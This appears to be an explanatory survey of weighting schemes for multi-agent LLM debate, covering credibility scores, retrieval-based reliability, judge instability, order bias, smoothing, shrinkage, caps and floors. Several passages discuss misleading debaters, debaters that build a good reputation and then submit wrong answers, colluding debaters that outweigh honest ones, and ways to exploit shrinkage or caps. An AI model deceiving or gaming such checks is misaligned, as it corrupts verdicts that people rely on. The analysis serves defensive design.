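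A plain majority vote did better than credibility scores on GSM8K with all three models, but worse on the MMLU questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to errors in dividing up the credit for long calculations, which sometimes led the system to favour misleading debaters. The majority vote could still succeed with three of five debaters misleading, because some of those three gave the right answer after the discussion.

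A test without discussion measures the effect of the weights more cleanly, because a formula picked the answer closest to the weighted average of all the answers. With Llama, credibility weights beat equal weights by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU. These gains are much smaller than most of those in the table.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of misleading debaters from one to four. Their method's accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of 31%, while the other methods never rose above 24%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The team did only slightly better than that even with four honest debaters.

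Accuracy depends heavily on the assistant. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the assistant, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell "by 54%". If that means percentage points, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 21.5%; if it means a share of the original accuracy, it fell to about 35%. Both are far below the 65% that the judge achieved without scores. The weaker assistant sometimes got the basic format wrong, for example by dividing the credit between two debaters when there were five.

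GPT-4o mini also made mistakes when the task was writing code, often giving full reward to programs that didn't work even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On 50 problems, a single Llama debater was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores was right 12% or 16% of the time, depending on how the debaters were connected.

### A record drawn from similar debates

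*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-MAD, a system in which each debater looks up past debates that resemble the current one and checks how the others did in them, rather than using a single running score. This partly solves the problem of judging a debater outside its best subject, if the memory contains enough similar questions.

To build the memory, three copies of a model with different expert roles first debated several hundred questions with known answers. The memory stores the state of each debate, all the answers and who was right. The state includes the question, the debater's previous answer, a summary of the discussion and how many debaters agreed. In a new debate, each debater retrieves past cases in a similar state, reads them, and uses them to estimate how reliable each of the others is:

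reliability = (total similarity of the cases in which the other debater was right) / (total similarity of all the cases)

Similarity here means how close the other debater's current answer is to its answer in the past case. Suppose A retrieves three cases, and B's current answer has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to its answers in them. If B was right in only the first two, its reliability is (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.74.

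Debater A never sees this estimate. The system marks B's answer as high confidence if the estimate is above 0.55, as low confidence if it is below 0.45, and leaves it unmarked in between. A debater at 0.56 therefore gets the same mark as one at 0.99, which limits how much influence a debater can gain from an inflated estimate. The marks affect only what the debaters write next, because the final verdict is a majority vote with equal weights.

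The retrieval rule may make these estimates too generous. After choosing its first case, the system gives each remaining candidate this value:

λ × similarity to the current debate × outcome − (1 − λ) × similarity to the cases already chosen

The outcome is 1 if the debater doing the search was right in that case and 0 if it was wrong. λ is 1 minus 0.9 times the share of debaters who agree, so it is 0.4 when three debaters are split two to one. Jin and colleagues intend a strong majority to bring up cases that challenge it. But a case in which the searching debater was wrong gets no credit for relevance. When λ is 0.4, such a case would have to be at least 0.53 less similar to the cases already chosen to be chosen over a successful case with a similarity of 0.8 to the current debate. That should be rare, because all the candidates were selected for their similarity to the same debate. The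 retrieved cases are therefore probably mostly ones in which the searching debater was right, and the other debaters were probably right in them too, since debaters tend to agree.

### Slowing down a wrong majority

Jin and colleagues also prove a result about debates in which most debaters start with the same mistake. In their model, each message supporting the mistaken idea multiplies its odds against the right one by some factor, so m messages multiply the odds by that factor m times. If every debater in the majority has a weight α between 0 and 1 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the majority's m messages have the effect of only α × m messages at full weight.

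For example, if each message doubles the odds of the mistaken idea, two mistaken debaters multiply those odds by 4. With α = 0.5, they multiply the odds by only 2, so the majority still pushes towards the wrong answer, but less strongly.

The result assumes that a debater's answer depends only on the underlying idea and the debater itself, not on how the others phrased their arguments. It also assumes that the system has already given the mistaken majority a low weight. A low weight would slow a correct majority by the same amount. R2-MAD adds a mark such as "low confidence" to the text instead of applying α directly, and a model that reads the mark may not halve the effect of the message.

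The experiments give some evidence that the marks work. Jin and colleagues tested them on questions that most debaters in an ordinary debate had initially answered wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B on engineering questions, the marks cut the rate at which correct debaters switched to a wrong answer from 41% to 25.5%. Across twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, this rate fell in nine, and the rate at which wrong debaters switched to the right answer rose in nine. One exception was Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where correct debaters gave up their answers more often with the marks (29.4%) than without them (22.2%).

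On the same kind of questions, R2-MAD with Qwen2.5-7B was right 29.4% of the time in economics and 27.1% in engineering, compared with 17.6% and 17.4% for ordinary debate. Part of this gain may come from selecting questions on which the ordinary debates started without a correct majority. The models' answers vary from run to run, so if R2-MAD's debaters wrote new first answers, some of its debates would have started with a correct majority.

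### Benchmark results for R2-MAD

These are average accuracies over hard mathematics problems, economics, engineering and TruthfulQA. The vote takes the most common of nine separate answers, the same number that three debaters give over three rounds.

| Model | One answer | Vote over nine answers | Ordinary debate | R2-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
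| Gemma-3-4B | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.4% | Not tested | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.6% | Not tested | 64.8% | 66.1% |

R2-MAD beat the best alternative tested with every model, but only by 0.9 to 2.1 points. With 753 test questions in all, chance could produce a difference of about 5 points between two independent runs. The methods were tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, and five results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. R2-MAD also took about one and a half to two times as long as ordinary debate.

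To find out which part of the system helped, Jin and colleagues removed the marks and the retrieved cases in turn:

| Model | Ordinary debate | Marks only | Retrieved cases only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.4% | 48.4% | 49.0% | 50.5% |

Marks alone, the part that weights debaters by reliability, added at most 1.1 points to ordinary debate and nothing for Gemma. They added 1.2 to 2.2 points when the debaters could also read the retrieved cases. With Qwen3-8B, the cases seem not to have helped, since marks alone did slightly better than marks and cases together. The paper gives Gemma's average with retrieved cases only as 47.9%, but the four benchmark results for that setup average 49.0%.

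Reading past cases doesn't explain the whole gain. Jin and colleagues gave a single model cases from the same memory and tested it on economics and TruthfulQA. Averaged over Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, its accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 59.9% without the cases and 66.3% for R2-MAD. R2-MAD's accuracy fell to 63.5% when the cases were chosen at random, but by only 0.6 points when λ was fixed at 0.75. So most of the benefit of careful retrieval doesn't depend on adjusting it to the level of agreement.

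### Grading answers when nobody has the answer key

In these experiments, both methods learned from benchmarks with answer keys. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave their assistant a reference solution before it rewarded the team on mathematics problems, and R2-MAD's memory records which debaters were right. A system can apply an existing record to a new question without knowing the answer, but someone has to grade the debaters to update the record or start one in a new subject. For the contract question, a court might not provide the answer for years, if it ever does.

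R2-MAD was tested on each benchmark with a fixed memory built from other questions in that benchmark, so the experiments don't show what happens when the subject changes. Jin and colleagues expect the memory to become less useful in that case, and warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

Agreement among the debaters can substitute for an answer key. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates reliability without labelled answers, and Zhang and colleagues combine agreement with a small model's check of each answer. When no debaters were misleading, MiniRep did better than an equal vote on mathematics but worse on some other measures.

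Agreement with the majority is a poor guide to reliability if debaters make the same mistakes. Take the earlier example in which A is right 80% of the time and B 70%, and suppose C always copies B. B and C then form the majority on every question, and A agrees with them only 62% of the time. Ranking the debaters by agreement would put A last, although A is the most accurate. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the combined influence of debaters built on the same model, but different models can share mistakes too.

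A stronger model could grade the answers instead, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it might then be better to give that model the question directly. Grading makes more sense when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For code, a system can run the tests, which should be more reliable than having GPT-4o mini read them and predict whether the program passes.

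## Why the same argument can get a different weight

When an assistant scores the current argument, it may give the same text a different score on a second reading, or if it reads the text after another debater's instead of before. The debater then gains or loses weight even though the argument hasn't changed. A debater's record is more dependable because it stays the same each time someone looks it up.

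### Instability, bias and justified changes

A weight is unstable if it changes while the question, the arguments and the debaters' accuracy stay the same. A bias is a consistent error in one direction. A change in weight is justified if it follows relevant new information, such as an objection that exposes a mistake.

Suppose A's argument in the contract example deserves a score of 0.6:

| Scores from the assistant | What happened |
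|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 for the same text | Instability |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for the same text | Bias |
| 0.6, then 0.3 after B quotes the exception | A justified change |

Averaging several runs reduces instability but doesn't correct a consistent bias. The first row averages 0.6, but the second stays at 0.9 however many runs the designer averages. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports mostly bias in twelve models that scored essays. Nine of them were consistent enough after a single scoring, but each model's scores were off in its own direction, so repeating the scoring makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

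A bias can also make the weights unstable. Suppose an assistant always gives more weight to the first argument it reads. Debater A benefits every time if it always goes first, but if the system shuffles the debaters, A's weight changes with its position.

To measure the effect of order or wording, a designer also has to know how often the result changes when the same prompt is repeated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract that rate from the rate of change after reordering or rewording, and call the difference the excess. If swapping two answers changes 24% of verdicts and repeating the same prompt changes 10%, the excess is 14 percentage points.

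### Scores for reworded travel plans

The most detailed measurement of unstable weights comes from travel planning. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models score plans for groups of travellers who wanted different things. The weights apply to travellers rather than debaters, so the results are only indirect evidence about debate.

Zheng and colleagues wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan for each of five real travel requests and each of four group sizes (two, three, five and eight people), which made 60 plans. They then reworked each plan in 55 ways without changing its meaning. Some variants discussed the travellers in a different order, some turned prose into lists, and some moved the evidence about a badly served traveller. Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored every variant from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, and scored each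 unchanged original five times in the same way.

This table gives the variance of the scores for the good and medium plans, averaged over the three models:

| | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text scored again | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Reworded text | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.10 |

With eight travellers, rewording a plan produced about 2.6 times as much variance in its score as scoring it again. A variance of 1.10 means scores typically differed from their average by about one point out of ten. The variance peaked at five travellers rather than rising steadily with group size. For poor plans it fell from 0.86 to 0.25, perhaps because those scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

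Gemini gave identical scores to identical text, but changing the order in which one plan discussed its three travellers raised the plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. A model that scores the same text consistently can therefore still change its score when the same content is reordered.

### How much of this comes from the weights

A plan's score can change because the weights change or because opinions about how well the plan serves each traveller change. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini rate each traveller's satisfaction and assign each traveller a weight. They multiplied each rating by its weight and added the results to get the plan's score. They then calculated how much each variant's score moved because its weights differed from each traveller's average weight across the variants.

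With eight travellers, this weight drift moved the score by 14% of its standard deviation on average and by 38% at the 95th percentile. With two travellers, the figures were 3% and 11%.

These percentages represent small amounts because the standard deviation measures the spread among rewordings of a single plan, not the difference between good plans and bad ones. Based on the other published figures, 14% is about 0.11 points on the ten-point scale. Drift accounted for only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores, so most of the instability came from the ratings.

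Single cases can be much worse. In one plan for five people, Gemini gave 0.30 of the weight to each of the two travellers it had rated 1 and 2, instead of their usual 0.23 and 0.25. It took the extra weight from the other three, rated 8, 8 and 6, and the score fell by 0.69 points.

### Why drift matters more when debaters disagree

In any weighted sum, including one over debaters, moving weight from one rating to another changes the total by the weight moved times the difference between the ratings. Suppose debater A rates "yes" at 0.9 and debater B rates it at 0.2. With equal weights, the total is 0.55. Moving 0.05 of the weight from B to A raises the total to 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585, an increase of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. If both debaters had rated "yes" at 0.9, moving the weight would not have changed the total.

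Zheng and colleagues extend this to n sources:

1. Let d be the drift in a source's weight and r its rating. The error in the total is the sum of d × r.
2. The weights always add up to 1, so the drifts add up to 0. Subtracting the average rating from every r therefore leaves the error unchanged. Call the result c, so that the error is the sum of d × c.
3. Assume that every weight drifts with the same variance, v, and that all pairs of weights are related in the same way. Because the drifts cancel out, the covariance of any two must be −v / (n − 1).
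4. The variance of the error is then v times the sum of c², minus v / (n − 1) times the sum of c_i × c_j over all pairs of different sources, counting each pair in both orders. The c values add up to 0, so this second sum equals minus the sum of c².
5. Adding the two parts gives v × n / (n − 1) × the sum of c². If D is the variance of the ratings (the sum of c² divided by n), the result is:

variance of the error = n² / (n − 1) × v × D

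c is 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B, so D is 0.1225. If each weight typically drifts by 0.05, v is 0.0025 and the variance is 4 × 0.0025 × 0.1225 = 0.001225. Its square root is 0.035, as before.

The factor n² / (n − 1) rises from 4 for two sources to about 9.1 for eight, but this alone doesn't make larger groups less stable, because weights get smaller as a group grows and their drift usually does too. In the travel experiment, weights varied by about 5% of their size with two travellers and 11% with eight. As the average weight fell from 0.5 to 0.125, the typical drift fell from roughly 0.025 to 0.013. If the ratings were equally varied, the formula would give a slightly smaller error for eight travellers, yet the measured shift was about five times larger. The ratings probably differed more in the larger groups. Gemini may also have tended to move weight towards the travellers it rated lowest,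 as it did in the plan for five. The third step doesn't allow for that tendency.

In a debate, a small shift in weight can change the verdict if the total is close to the threshold. If A has a weight of 0.45 and B has 0.55, "yes" wins with 0.515. Moving another 0.05 from A to B lowers the total to 0.48, and "no" wins. A small shift can also matter in a plain weighted vote. In the earlier example with three debaters, A gained control of every verdict when its weight rose from 0.45 to 0.51. If its weight varied between those values, A would control the verdict in some runs but not others.

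The weights may well drift by a different amount for debaters than for travellers. Nobody can look up how much each traveller ought to count, so a model has little to keep its weights stable. A debater's proper weight depends on its accuracy, so an assistant that knows the debater's record can base its score on that.

### Fixing the weights before scoring the answers

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DECOMPR, sets the weights before a model reads any plan. It uses only the request and the travellers' profiles to give each traveller a difficulty score, d, which rises with strict requirements, preferences and conflicts with other travellers. The weights are:

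weight of traveller i = e^(d_i / τ) / (sum of e^(d_j / τ) over all travellers)

With τ = 2 and difficulty scores of 5, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A larger τ brings them closer to equal. The system then rates the plan separately for each traveller, so no model weighs the travellers' wishes against each other while reading the plan.

To test the weights alone, Zheng and colleagues kept Gemini's ratings and recalculated the scores. These are the variances across rewordings for the good and medium plans:

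| Weights | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers | Growth from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Gemini for each variant | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.58 times |
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.20 times |
| DECOMPR, τ = 5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.18 times |

With eight travellers, DECOMPR's weights reduced the variance by about a fifth. They made no difference with five travellers and slightly increased the variance with two, and that increase also makes the growth figure look better. Most of the variance remained because the ratings were as unstable as before. Drift alone can't explain the whole reduction with eight travellers. More even weights may also have averaged out more of the noise in the ratings.

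Zheng and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train a travel-planning model. On 650 new tasks, its plans scored 7.07 for how well they served the group, compared with 6.50 after training on a single overall score and 6.17 before training. Fairness was 49.8, compared with 46.4 and 48.1. But DECOMPR also checks facts with tools, and no other trained version combined those checks with equal weights, so the gains may not come from the fixed weights. Zheng and colleagues write that the advantage over the single overall score grows on harder tasks. The advantage in fairness does grow, from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but the advantage in serving the group shrinks from 11.2% to 5.8%.

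Each debater's weight could instead be set from its record alone. The weight then wouldn't depend on wording or order, but it also couldn't respond to the current argument, and a wrong weight would bias every verdict in the same way. Weights set from records can also be unstable. If they depend on correlations between debaters' errors, they can change sharply when the sample changes.

A less drastic option is to fix the criteria and let the scores vary. Feng and colleagues had judge models write their own criteria for a question, which cut the rate of inconsistent comparisons by 16.1%.

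### Repeated runs that disagree

A model may score the same text differently from one run to the next, even with the same criteria and prompt, because it normally picks each word partly at random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each on the same texts. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with a news article. Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, with 0.8 as the usual standard. Accuracy weights consistent and inconsistent summaries equally.

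| Model | Agreement with itself | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Agreement was lower when the models compared two chatbots' conversations. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

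A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off the randomness makes a score repeatable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off lowers accuracy, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

An average over many questions can hide this instability, so a designer who compares only the overall accuracy of two runs could easily conclude that the assistant is stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged evaluation moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of individual prompts.

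Rankings can be less stable than scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases, but the same version or versions ranked first all three times for only 41% of the tables. A system that follows the highest-scoring debater could therefore switch debaters quite often between runs.

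Averaging several runs reduces the problem. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times. The reliability of its scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used 50 runs per question, reports diminishing returns after about 20. Even five runs for every argument in every round would multiply the assistant's cost by five. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the average converges on the model's own way of weighting, which may not be the one the designer wanted.

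### The order of the arguments

The order in which a model sees two texts can affect its verdict more than chance variation does, at least in older models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

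Newer models seem much more consistent. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers hardly changed the verdicts of five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That consistency may depend on how close the answers are in quality. Feng and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of comparisons when the same model had written all the answers. Debaters built on one model could produce similarly close comparisons.

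Judges also tend to reverse their verdicts on pairs where they are unreliable anyway. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judge models were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. A system that runs both orders could treat a reversal as a tie.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, speaking order in a live debate mattered most when the debaters had similar ability. The stronger model gained 21 points of influence by speaking first, but this gain shrank by about 0.39 points for every point of accuracy by which it outperformed the weaker model when each answered alone.

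Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Their numerical output and low cost make them appealing as assistants, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The other answer was equally correct and only less clear, so the models weren't necessarily endorsing false answers, but the tone made them less likely to favor the clearer one. Good calibration didn't protect the models from these effects of order and tone.

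### Summaries and criticism that nobody checks

Motger and colleagues note that judges usually read the whole debate, but some see only a summary written by another model. In the contract debate, the same argument can count for more or less depending on whether the summary includes the exception that B found. If it doesn't, the judge has to rely on B's reliability score or on how confident B sounds.

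A judge can also miss the deciding step when it reads an argument. Elasky and colleagues ran debates between a proposer and a critic, and measured how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising what the debaters had written. Debate's gain over hearing only the proposer is in percentage points of macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal importance.

| Judge | Gain from debate | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
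|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked less when a critic was present and treated its objections as testimony. This doesn't prove that checking caused the other judges' gains, because the critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts.

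Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that Qwen3.5-35B's recall as a judge, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder questions, which would account for some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approve the critic's view, even though they are instructed to verify the solution. If so, a verdict can depend heavily on one debater even when the judge appears to check the argument.

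A mathematics test added later complicates the result for gpt-oss-20B. The model's accuracy was 5 points higher after a debate than after a long defence by the proposer alone. But its macro-F1 was just as high when it was given only the solution, with no defence or critic (0.750, compared with 0.746 after a full debate). The critic seems only to have offset the damage from the one-sided defence.

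None of these experiments used a separate summariser. A direct test would give the same judge the full debate in one condition and a summary in the other, and count how often the verdict changed. Some systems may not need a summary. In the pairings where debate helped, the critic's first message produced all the measurable gain and later rebuttals added none, so the judge could read the solution and one criticism in full.

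## Smoothing and other ways to limit one debater's influence

Unstable scores do less harm if no single score can move the verdict far. Damping is any method, such as smoothing, that limits how far or how fast one score, weight or round can move the verdict. A designer can damp the scores, the weights or the verdict, and each choice protects against a different problem.

Averaging scores helps when the assistant misreads an argument once. Limiting the weights helps even when the assistant overrates debater A in every round, because the limit applies regardless of why the score is high. Averaging verdicts, as Debate-Feedback does, helps when a whole round goes wrong, but it doesn't account for which debater caused the problem.

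None of these methods undoes persuasion. If A talks B and C into a wrong answer, every set of weights produces that answer. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed models of different sizes and found that the others' opinions moved to the larger model's, even on a task with no right answer. Limiting the larger model's final weight would not reduce this influence. A designer would have to act before the answers are weighted, for example by restricting which debaters read each other, as Sun and colleagues do.

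### A running average of rubric scores

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, smooth the scores. In their system, MACI, two debaters diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms:

1. Each debater gives a probability for every diagnosis it considers, with arguments and cited evidence.
2. A panel of three models scores each argument from 0 to 1. The score is the average of three marks, for the evidence, the logic and the relevance to the question.
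3. The system averages each debater's scores for the round and updates its running average: new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × this round's score. Both debaters start at 0.5.
4. Each debater's weight is its running average divided by the sum of the two.
5. The verdict is the weighted average of the debaters' probabilities.

Chang and Chang call the scoring models judges, but these models serve as assistants. In one example, an argument that joint pain points to chikungunya rather than dengue receives scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 1.00, an average of about 0.92. It would presumably receive the same scores if the patient turned out to have dengue, so the scores measure the quality of the argument.

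Suppose the panel gives A 0.95 and B 0.60 in every round:

| Rounds completed | A's running average | B's running average | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.520 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.549 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| Any number, without smoothing | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

If the panel overrates A every time, smoothing only delays the error, as it does with Debate-Feedback's verdicts. MACI's diagnosis debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and by the third round A already has about 60% of the extra weight it would have without smoothing.

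If the panel gives these scores by mistake in the first round only, and then gives both debaters 0.75, A's weight is 0.53 after one round and still 0.52 after three. Without smoothing, it would be 0.61 in the first round and exactly 0.50 afterwards. Smoothing makes the error smaller but longer-lasting, so it helps most when the mistake comes in the final round.

Smoothing also delays the effect of good evidence. Suppose A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6 for two rounds, then B exposes a serious mistake, and A drops to 0.3 while B rises to 0.9. A's weight would be 0.25 without smoothing, but it is 0.49 with the running average. A debater could exploit this by arguing carefully at first and saving a misleading claim for the end.

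If a system carries records forward, a debater can also build a good reputation over many questions and then start submitting wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested such debaters with their system, MiniRep, which tracks recent quality separately from long-term quality. On programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight tests with these debaters and tied in two, but the margins were only one to three points on 100 tasks.

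### What the tests of MACI show

To test the weights, Chang and Chang replaced them with equal ones. Accuracy on 1,500 diagnosis cases fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. Their appendix reports a loss of 2.0 points but cites the same results table, which shows a loss of 3.0. Chance could produce a difference of about 3 points between two independent runs of this size, but both versions ran on the same cases, which should make the comparison more precise.

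It isn't obvious how the weights produced this gain. In the two cases that Chang and Chang describe in detail, the debaters finish with nearly the same probabilities, so any weights would give the same diagnosis. The weights may matter in debates that end without agreement. They may also affect when a debate stops, because the stopping rule uses the weighted average.

The comparison doesn't test smoothing, because it has no version with unsmoothed scores. A second experiment, on political news articles, also lacks one. Its measure, the average distance of ratings from neutral, is questionable because a system that called every article neutral would get a perfect result. On a scale from −2 to 2, that distance was 0.18 with equal weights and 0.12 with the full system.

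The scores seem fairly stable. When Chang and Chang replaced the main scoring model with one from another family in 100 debates, the higher-scoring debater changed in only two or three, depending on how they handled near ties. Reversing the debaters' order for 50 arguments moved the scores by 0.038 on average. In the first round of the example above, raising A's score by that much would add about 0.3 percentage points to A's weight with smoothing and 0.9 without.

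The order test is odd, however, because the scoring models supposedly never see the opponent's text. If so, there is hardly any order to reverse, and the 0.038 may mostly reflect variation between runs. Agreement within the panel was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual standard of 0.8. Another problem is that the rule for choosing scorers assigns Claude 3 Opus to debates that involve Gemini, so Claude would score its own arguments in a debate between the two.

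### Pulling the weights towards equality

A designer can also change the weights directly. Suppose the scores give A, B and C weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. In a plain vote, A decides every verdict alone. One remedy, shrinkage, mixes the weights with equal ones:

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ / n

Here n is the number of debaters, and λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (an equal vote). Another remedy is to raise each weight to a power below 1, for example by taking its square root, and divide by the new total. Liu and colleagues do the reverse to exaggerate differences.

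The table compares these methods with two that the next sections explain. The last column is the average probability of "yes" if A puts it at 90% and B and C each put it at 30%.

| Method | A | B | C | Does A decide a vote alone? | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | 72% |
| Halfway to equal (λ = 0.5) | 0.517 | 0.267 | 0.217 | Yes | 61% |
| Square roots | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 | Yes | 61% |
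| Floor by fixed share (α = 0.1) | 0.663 | 0.213 | 0.123 | Yes | 70% |
| Cap of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No | 54% |

Moving the weights halfway to equal doesn't change the result of any vote, because A still outweighs B and C combined. B and C together can outvote A only if λ exceeds about 0.55 or the power falls to about 0.44. Smoothing has a more gradual effect when the system averages probabilities.

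Shrinkage reduces errors in the estimated weights, but it also reduces real differences between debaters. With λ = 0.5, it halves both, so an error of 0.10 in a weight becomes 0.05. In forecasting, Clemen and Winkler proposed shrinking weights towards equality in 1986. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) explains that this often works because equal weights, though they may be wrong, don't vary with the sample. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) finds that tighter restrictions on weights usually lower the variance of a combined forecast and increase its bias.

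The best λ therefore depends on how much evidence supports the weights. A designer with ten graded answers per debater should presumably shrink the weights much more than one with a thousand. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes a way to choose λ from data.

A debater could get around shrinkage by overstating its reliability slightly more. With λ = 0.5, any raw weight above 0.667 still gives A control. A debater could also enter the debate under several names, because each name would receive an equal share.

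Weights can also be so close to equal that they have no effect. In *POIROT* (2026), where models vote on which part of a system caused a failure, replacing the weights with equal ones changed no result in any test. Counting how many verdicts differ from an equal vote is an easy way to check whether damped weights still affect the outcome.

### A cap on each debater's weight

A cap sets a maximum, c, and gives the excess to the other debaters:

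new weight = the smaller of the old weight and c

With c = 0.40, A's weight falls by 0.30. If that 0.30 is split between B and C in proportion to their weights, they end up with 0.40 and 0.20. If it is split equally, they end up with 0.35 and 0.25. B and C together can outvote A either way. A program that cuts A to 0.40 and then divides all three weights by their total of 0.70 would put A back above the cap, at 0.571.

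Even a correct cap doesn't stop A from winning when the system averages probabilities. In the table, the weighted average of A's 90% and the two estimates of 30% is still above 50%.

In a yes/no vote with three debaters, any cap below 0.5 produces the same verdicts as an equal vote, because any two debaters can outvote the third. Debater A therefore either decides every verdict or has the same power as the others. With more debaters, A's power can fall between these extremes.

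Unlike smoothing, the cap protects against a lasting overestimate of A, but it lowers accuracy if A really is much better. If A is right 95% of the time and B and C 70%, with independent errors, following A is right 95% of the time and the capped vote 88.9%. If A is right only 80% of the time, the cap raises accuracy from 80% to 82.6%. A designer who is unsure which of these two figures for A is correct should use the cap only if the 80% figure is at least 70% likely.

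Several debaters working together can get around a cap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a ten-debater system in which three debaters with high reputations submit the same wrong answer to a geometry problem and outweigh seven honest ones. A cap of 0.15 would limit the three to a combined weight of 0.45, but four such debaters could still reach 0.60. MiniRep's limit on debaters that share a model helps only if the system has a record of which model each debater uses, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry provides it.

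### Floors for debaters that may recover

A floor guarantees each debater a minimum weight. The best-known method is fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998. They designed it for cases in which the best forecaster changes over time, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) explains. After each question with a known answer, the system takes two steps:

1. It multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the worse the debater did, and divides by the total. Call the result v.
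2. It sets the new weight to (1 − α) × v + α / n.

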